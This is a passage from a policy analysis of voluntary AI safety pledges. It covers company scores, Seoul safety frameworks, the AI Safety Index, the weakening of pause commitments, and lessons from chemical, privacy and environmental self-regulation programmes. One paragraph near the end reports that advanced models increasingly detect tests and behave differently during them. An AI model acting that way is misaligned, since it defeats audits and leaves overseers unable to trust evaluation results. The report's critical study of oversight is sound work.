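| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 | No |
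| Palantir | 47% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 40% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection AI | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

The companies scored 53% on average. Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, averaging 22.9% in the paper's detailed results and 17% in its abstract. Half of them scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Their silence on this promise is surprising, because a reward only works if people know about it.

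### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. These comparisons mostly reflect the same difference, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection AI. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, so there is little sign that signing early mattered by itself.

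Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that the July group's extra time to publish documents explains much of the difference between the July and September groups, since the September group had also had more than 15 months. They hypothesize that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Guarding model weights, for example, means little to a company that mostly builds on other developers' models, yet the White House asked all 16 companies for essentially the same things. They also note that the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies comply, which could be a benefit of membership. But they have no scores from before July 2023, so they cannot tell whether signing the commitments or joining the Forum changed what any company did.

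Some of the Forum members' lead comes from the way Wang and colleagues awarded points. Forum membership could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a group that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, Forum members average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%. The gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has some other cause. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body set up by a government agency, which raised every score by about three percentage points and did not affect the gap.

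The indicator for sharing information with government has a similar problem. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, both for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The agreements were a real step that few companies had taken. But a summit host that used these scores to choose guests would partly be rewarding companies because a government had already chosen them.

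Several other points are hard to interpret. Anthropic got four of its 24 points for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although it made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft.

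These scores describe companies at the end of 2024, when Anthropic's main model was Claude 3.5. Every one of these developers has since released far more capable systems. A less formal check in mid-2024 had produced similar results. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws.

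### What companies promised in Seoul

Between the two sets of commitments, Britain had trouble getting companies to keep a more demanding promise. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

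In Seoul a month later, Britain and South Korea asked mainly for documents. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. It would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. It would also say how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks down.

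This was a more serious commitment than most of the White House promises, since a company that kept it might have to abandon a model it had spent a lot of money training. But the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some way behind could argue that it had nothing to assess. Signatories could also change their approach later if they published their reasons, and could withhold sensitive commercial details. They did not include an exception for a company whose competitors were less careful, though several of them later wanted one.

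### Who published a safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. An undated copy of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows OpenAI's framework still in beta and xAI's still a draft, so it probably dates from soon after the Paris summit. By then, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published nothing that METR counted.

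Four more companies joined after Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page recorded new signatories as late as 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline. Of the four, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

Ten out of sixteen is a fairly good record for a promise with no penalty, but that figure includes weak documents as well as strong ones. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, compared what each company had published with every part of the promise. Most signatories had failed on at least one part, according to its announcement of 19 February 2025, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). They included Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not. The announcement quotes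 Jimmy Pham, who wanted governments and civil society to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December 2025, still found twelve frameworks from twenty signatories. It also recorded what each framework contained, so readers can see how many of the original sixteen signatories had covered the main points.

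| Original signatories | Published a framework | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | For both development and release |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | For release only |
| Naver | Yes | No | For release only |
| Cohere | Yes | No | None |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | – | – |
| Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | – | – |

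Six of the sixteen therefore had thresholds and both kinds of stopping condition on paper. METR noted only whether a framework had such a condition, so a weak one could also count.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai) almost sixteen months after the deadline.

A published framework may also have little effect inside the company. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, but it relied on xAI's own survey answers, just as the progress reports at the Seoul summit relied on companies' own accounts. The reviewers for the 2026 index found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

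California's Senate Bill 53 now makes part of this promise a legal requirement for the largest developers, which must publish a framework and follow it. A framework from a company covered by the law is therefore weaker evidence of unusual care than one published in 2023, when publishing was voluntary, but a company that ignores its framework now risks legal penalties as well as embarrassment.

### The AI Safety Index

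The Future of Life Institute has published its index four times since November 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, press reports and test results on nine companies and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six categories. The experts graded the categories closest to their expertise, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades.

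Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. No company scored above a D+ on plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

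Companies can gain credit in this index for making promises, much as they could in the White House study. Five of the ten indicators in the information-sharing category concern voluntary co-operation, including signing the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's survey. This credit does not seem to decide the top of the ranking. Removing the whole category and averaging the other five letter grades still puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta first to fourth, in that order.

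The institute acknowledges a more basic limitation of the index. Its staff could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true, so the index can fail to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Comparisons with China are especially difficult because Chinese developers face binding national rules, including security assessments before they release a product, and make fewer voluntary promises partly for that reason. Reviewers had a summary of those rules, but they may still learn less from a missing safety framework at Alibaba than from one at Mistral.

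Mistral objected to the whole approach. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argued that the index penalises this, because its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also called "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk in itself, and said the remedy is outside scrutiny of open models.

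Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard for a developer that has released the model's weights. But Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, the category that contains this indicator, while Mistral got an F. Openness doesn't explain the missing framework either, because the text in which Mistral promised one in Seoul made no exception for open models.

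The Future of Life Institute is not neutral either. Axios notes that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. In early 2026 it also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which is listed among the announcements in its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. A panel with other priorities might have given higher grades overall, or more weight to bias and privacy. The campaign matters less for findings that anyone can check, such as which companies have published a framework.

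### How four companies weakened their promises to pause

The 2026 index also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, its four highest-graded companies, for weakening or dropping promises to pause. All four had said they would stop work, whatever their rivals did, if a model approached certain danger levels and they could not make it safe. The finding removes one reason for treating these four as more careful than xAI or Mistral, but it does not show that they are less careful, because a company that never made this promise had nothing to withdraw.

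The reviewers said that OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. One reviewer thought the companies shared the principle that a company need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors have no similar ones. If every developer adopts that principle, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

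Anthropic explained its decision in the most detail. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company "committed to pause the development and deployment process" if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it. Anthropic replaced this with a new version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

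- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
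- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

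The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

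Neither promise covers a close race in which even one rival is careless. Racing is most tempting in that case, and a promise to wait would require the greatest sacrifice. In terms of costly signals, Anthropic has kept the parts of its pledge that are easier to honour and given up the hardest part, from which outsiders had been able to learn the most about the company.

Anthropic did add some duties. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances, and will commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. These duties make it easier to catch the company breaking its remaining promises. Anthropic also says the old policy partly worked, because it pushed the company to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks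 within months. This is Anthropic's own account, but it suggests that a voluntary promise can change what a developer builds as long as keeping it is not too burdensome.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also admits that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless.

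Whichever reading of the wording is right, anyone who had praised Anthropic for a firm promise to pause had credited it with more than it had guaranteed. Anthropic did publish its reasons for changing its approach, as the Seoul signatories had agreed to do. But a promise to stop only if rivals stop too is weaker than its Seoul commitment, which was not to build a model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds, regardless of what rivals did.

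Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Clifford had warned MPs of this kind of competitive pressure in 2023. The explanation is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it is not only an excuse. Four developers with different owners and business models all retreated from the same promise, as one would expect if competition made it hard to keep.

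Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all such calls depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. None of the three companies has offered to slow down or pause first. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4.

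### Did invitations follow the grades?

The hosts in New Delhi in February 2026 and Évian in June could have used the previous edition of the index, since the July one was not yet out. The institute released that earlier edition on 3 December 2025, and the press covered it widely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) led with its finding that the big developers were far short of emerging global standards, and Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, highlighted the very low marks for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI on extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute gives the December grades beside the new ones, so readers can compare the December grades with the two guest lists.

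| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Behind the New Delhi pledges | On the Évian list | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes (Google) | Yes | C |
| Meta | D | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No | D- |
| xAI | D | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek | D | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | No | Yes | F |

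The three companies with the best grades were on both lists, and four of the five with a D or D- were on neither. Hosts could have produced this pattern by rewarding safety, or by choosing leading Western developers without knowing about the index, because the same three companies were also among the leaders in capability and three of the four missing ones were Chinese.

Meta and xAI make a better test because both are American and both had a D. The reviewers had ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth in December, yet Meta was on both lists and xAI was on neither, which the grades cannot explain. But French officials said their list was incomplete, and xAI may have turned down an invitation or decided not to sign the Indian pledges.

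Most of the companies on the two lists had no grade. The December edition covered four of the eleven behind the New Delhi pledges and four of the twelve known to have been at Évian. It left out Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as the smaller national companies. Officials who wanted to choose guests by safety would have needed another way to assess most of these companies.

Mistral's record was easy to check. It had missed the deadline it accepted in Seoul, and it still had no framework when France welcomed it to Évian sixteen months later. The French government did not need an index to discover this, because the pledge was tied to a summit that France itself had hosted. The government evidently wanted a French developer to attend more than it wanted to enforce the pledge.

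Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause four days after the New Delhi summit closed, and France still invited its chief executive to Évian in June. Inflection AI is the closest example of a company losing its place. It never published a framework and stopped appearing on the guest lists after Seoul, but there is no evidence that any host left it out for that reason.

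## Does recognition make companies safer, or does it go to those already careful?

A company with a good safety record may have won recognition because of it, or may have improved because of the recognition. For AI pledges, it is almost impossible to tell which happened, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Researchers have had better data in other industries, and their results are mostly discouraging. Two well-known programmes attracted members that were worse than average, and chemical companies that joined one of them did not pollute less as a result, although they probably had fewer accidents.

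### Separating a real effect from a selection effect

Suppose a year after a pledge, the signatories score 75 out of 100 for safety and other companies score 45. The 30-point gap could have very different causes.

| | Signatories, before and after | Other companies, before and after | Effect of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories were already careful | 70, then 75 | 40, then 45 | 0 |
| Signing changed them | 50, then 75 | 40, then 45 | 20 |

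The last column is the signatories' gain minus the gain of similar companies that did not sign, a calculation economists call difference-in-differences. It fails if the two groups would have changed at different rates anyway. For example, a company might sign because it has just hired a large testing team, which would have raised its score even without the pledge.

The bias can also run the other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study of chemical plants, point out that companies may join a programme because they find it hard to improve and want help, which would make a useful programme look useless. To address this, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced the chemical company Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company might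 join, and its Louisiana plant would become a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

Neither method works on the White House commitments. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed, so there were no non-signatories to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe the same problem in other concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each promise, partly to show whether they changed anything. A report on their practices on the day they signed would help even more, because it would provide the missing baseline.

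### Voluntary programmes as clubs

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by the political scientists Potoski and Prakash, offers a theory of when such programmes should work. It treats a voluntary programme as a club whose members bear costs, mostly from meeting its standards, and in return share a good name that non-members cannot use. Outsiders can rarely check a company's own claim that its factory is clean, and the club's name saves them from having to. If the name is worth more than the standards cost, companies will do things they would not have done alone. The name loses value once everyone has joined, as a pledge does once every company has signed it.

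A club can fail because lax entry rules let careless companies join to look careful. It can also fail through free riding, when a company joins, skips the work and benefits from the reputation other members earn. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, finds that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where the standards are strong. A programme with weak standards can claim as much credit as a better one.

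Strict rules also have a drawback. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, examines US Environmental Protection Agency programmes that had to attract members while upholding standards. A demanding test keeps careless companies out, but it may also put off companies that would have improved if they had joined.

AI summits can be selective without selecting for safety. Places at Bletchley's testing session were scarce, but companies mostly got them by building powerful models, so a place there was not good evidence that a company was safe.

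### Responsible Care: more pollution, fewer accidents

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is the closest match to an AI pledge, because an industry under public suspicion wrote it and promised to behave better. King and Lenox describe its origins in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association created the programme in 1989 and required all its members to take part.

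Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no targets for reducing pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

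King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that US law required from larger plants whether or not their owners had joined the programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that did not, and they improved more slowly after joining. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. These results are only weak evidence that the programme did harm, but they do not support the idea that it helped.

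King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members started to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at the same rate. They suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. If so, joining reduced the pressure on members, which were the companies that most needed it.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent non-member. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain because an early draft, which used fewer plants and a somewhat different measure, found no average effect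 in most of its tests and increases of 7 to 9% in others. None of these studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied the same programme over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Both estimates show an improvement, so it is too simple to say that Responsible Care failed.

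A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI pledges may work the same way, doing the most about dangers that hurt the developer itself, such as model theft, and the least about dangers that fall mainly on other people.

The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. Companies therefore got some reputational benefit in years when membership was not making their plants cleaner. Anyone who judges an AI pledge by how much it reassures people could likewise mistake a better reputation for better safety.

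### What happened when Responsible Care added audits

From 2005 the chemical association tried the obvious remedy and required every member to have an outside auditor certify it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

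The programme's emphasis on management practices may explain this. An auditor can confirm that a plant has a procedure for reducing waste without finding that waste has fallen. Anthropic's yearly compliance review has the same limitation. A perfect result would show that the company followed its policy, but the policy might still be too weak.

### TRUSTe: a seal that attracted the wrong websites

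TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure their visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy, using data on about half a million popular sites from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site a unique email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

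| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The result held when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

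TRUSTe had both weaknesses described in club theory. Sites largely certified themselves, and TRUSTe revoked two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, so TRUSTe gave up revenue whenever it refused one.

The seal's early members were more trustworthy. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's later measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Well-known companies had given the seal its reputation, and less trustworthy ones then paid for the seal and benefited from that reputation. A summit pledge that begins with careful developers could likewise attract less careful ones if later hosts let anyone sign.

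TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, since a site might improve its privacy policy to win the seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied. Edelman's data show which sites had the seal, but not how it affected them. SiteAdvisor also tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not fully cover, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

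The Better Business Bureau examined applicants more closely for its rival seal, BBBOnLine. Only three of the seal's 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. The checks were slow, and the bureau eventually closed the seal to new applicants. Slow checks would matter less in AI, where a certifier would have to examine a dozen or so frontier developers instead of thousands of websites.

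### ISO 14001: better results with outside audits

ISO 14001, launched in 1996 by the International Organization for Standardization, is a standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. A factory has to review its practices, make a plan, and put named people in charge of carrying it out. Setting this up and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. Certified factories face a new audit every year.

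Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. To account for selection, they modelled which facilities would join, using past violations, inspections, emissions and other characteristics, and then estimated the effect of joining. Certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001 by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months out of 24. The average facility was in breach about 11% of the time. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities in a similar sample also cut their emissions more than others did.

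Recognition from regulators was part of the attraction of ISO 14001. All nine state and federal officials whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed regarded it as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard" among programmes of its type. But that official also said that few of them would have given a certified factory a free pass. This is a sensible way to treat a company that has joined a good programme. A summit host could likewise thank an AI company for taking part and continue to inspect it.

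Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list several studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance. They also suggest that heavily polluting factories might seek certification to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. Potoski and Prakash only conjecture that the audits explain their result, and audits later failed to improve Responsible Care, which counts against that explanation.

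### Which features made the difference

Outside checks seem to work best when someone can act on the results. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulated themselves. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing accident risk. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes evaluate members impartially and discipline them through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

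Public data are just as important for judging whether a programme works. Researchers discovered the problems with Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same way.

| Programme | Outside check | Penalty for failing | Comparable data on members and others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | No | Expulsion, never used | Yes | No fall in pollution, fewer accidents |
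| Responsible Care, 2005 to 2010 | Yes | Loss of certification | Yes | No further effect found |
| TRUSTe | Little | Two seals revoked in ten years | Only from an outside company | Members worse than others |
| ISO 14001 | Yes, yearly | Weak | Yes | Better in two studies, mixed in others |
| Nuclear institute | Yes | Regulator could close a plant | Not studied this way | Judged successful |
| White House pledge, 2023 | No | None | No | Effect unknown |
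| Bletchley testing, 2023 | By governments | None | No | Companies were slow to give access |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | Optional | None | Published policies only | Ten of 16 published a framework |
| New Delhi pledge, 2026 | No | None | Usage data promised for 2027 | Not yet due |

Bletchley came closest to the nuclear model, since governments would do the testing themselves. But Britain had no power to insist on access or to stop a release if a test went badly. Under the Seoul pledge, outsiders could easily see which companies had published a framework, but the pledge did not require anyone to let them check whether a company followed it.

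Voluntary disclosure has another drawback. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a list of what to attack, while a rival that discloses little avoids that risk. Careful companies would therefore have more reason to publish if every developer had to. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, wants independent certification for AI, so it has a position to defend, but the argument doesn't depend on certification.

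### Is AI different?

Defenders of AI pledges can reply that a handful of famous companies are much easier to watch than 1,500 chemical firms. Journalists and watchdogs named each company that missed the Seoul deadline. In theory, a small group may also have an advantage because one or two members may care enough about the group's reputation to do more than their share. King and Lenox list the small number of companies among the reasons the nuclear institute succeeded.

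However, they also list limited competition, and AI developers compete fiercely. Close attention has not been enough to hold developers to their hardest promises either. Four of them weakened their promises to pause and kept their places at summits. Embarrassment probably works best for promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a policy, because it matters less to a company than losing several months' sales.

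The speed of change in AI is a better argument for pledges. Companies can revise a voluntary policy in weeks, and good ideas can spread quickly, as Anthropic says its first safety framework did. That spread would improve companies that had promised nothing, so comparing signatories with everyone else would miss it. Responsible Care may have had a similar effect, since non-members were the ones who began improving faster after 1990.

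Rapid change also makes checking harder. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and behave differently during it. An AI audit could therefore produce a clean result that would not hold in ordinary use. Chemical auditors did not have this problem, because smoke from a chimney does not change in response to being measured.

### Can a pledge become a law?

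A pledge that changes nothing at first could still be useful if legislators later make it binding. Companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law requires a framework that covers much of what companies had promised in Seoul, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. It addresses free riding by applying to companies whether or not they signed a voluntary commitment, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

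Senate Bill 53 leaves out the most demanding requirements. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and none has to promise to stop if it cannot make a model safe. A company can also change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire an auditor. A stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

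California's law therefore supports the claim that legislators can draw the text of a law from a pledge, though they enacted mainly the parts that the leading companies already practised. The pledges may have made the law possible by showing that companies could accept its requirements. They may also have given legislators a milder option than the bill the governor had rejected. One law is not enough evidence to tell which influence was greater.

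TRUSTe is a warning that a voluntary programme can take the place of a law for years. Its founding companies preferred private seals to the privacy rules that the US Federal Trade Commission was threatening, and in 1999 the commission endorsed seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Edelman's figures suggest that by 2006 the commission was relying on a seal that untrustworthy sites were more likely to have than trustworthy ones. By contrast, California wrote its law within two years of the Seoul pledge, while outsiders were still checking who had kept the pledge.

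## Do advisory seats and closed briefings favour the largest companies?

Large companies have held most of the industry seats on the main bodies that advise governments on AI. In August 2026 a small group of them also learned the terms of an American scheme for reviewing new models. The government has refused to publish those terms, so the group has information its rivals lack, but the scheme's burdens fall mostly on the leading companies. No market data yet show whether the companies in the group have gained or lost from the scheme.

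### Three advisory bodies

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen were chief executives, and five ran companies or divisions that built frontier models: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum also had seats. The other nine members came from government, research and civil society.

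Mayorkas said he had deliberately left social media companies off the board, which excluded Meta even though it was also a frontier AI developer. In November 2024, the board helped write voluntary recommendations on what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each be responsible for. The Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025. Members had served for only nine months and their advice was not binding, so any commercial gain from their seats would be hard to trace.

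UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 39 people for his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, after an open call for nominations. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony each had an executive on it, and Hugging Face, a smaller company that hosts open-weight models, had a researcher. Most members came from governments, universities and civil society. In 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and UN member states agreed in 2025 to set up both. Neither proposal gives Google or OpenAI an obvious advantage over a smaller developer.

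The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is President Trump's panel of outside advisers. His science adviser Michael Kratsios and the investor David Sacks chair it. Trump picks the members and named the first 13 in March 2026, nearly all of them technology executives, founders or investors. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. None of the 13 came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

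A company's seat therefore depends heavily on who is in power. Mayorkas chose OpenAI and Anthropic and left out Meta, and two years later Trump did the reverse. But neither American body included a small AI developer.

### The White House lunch of 29 September 2026

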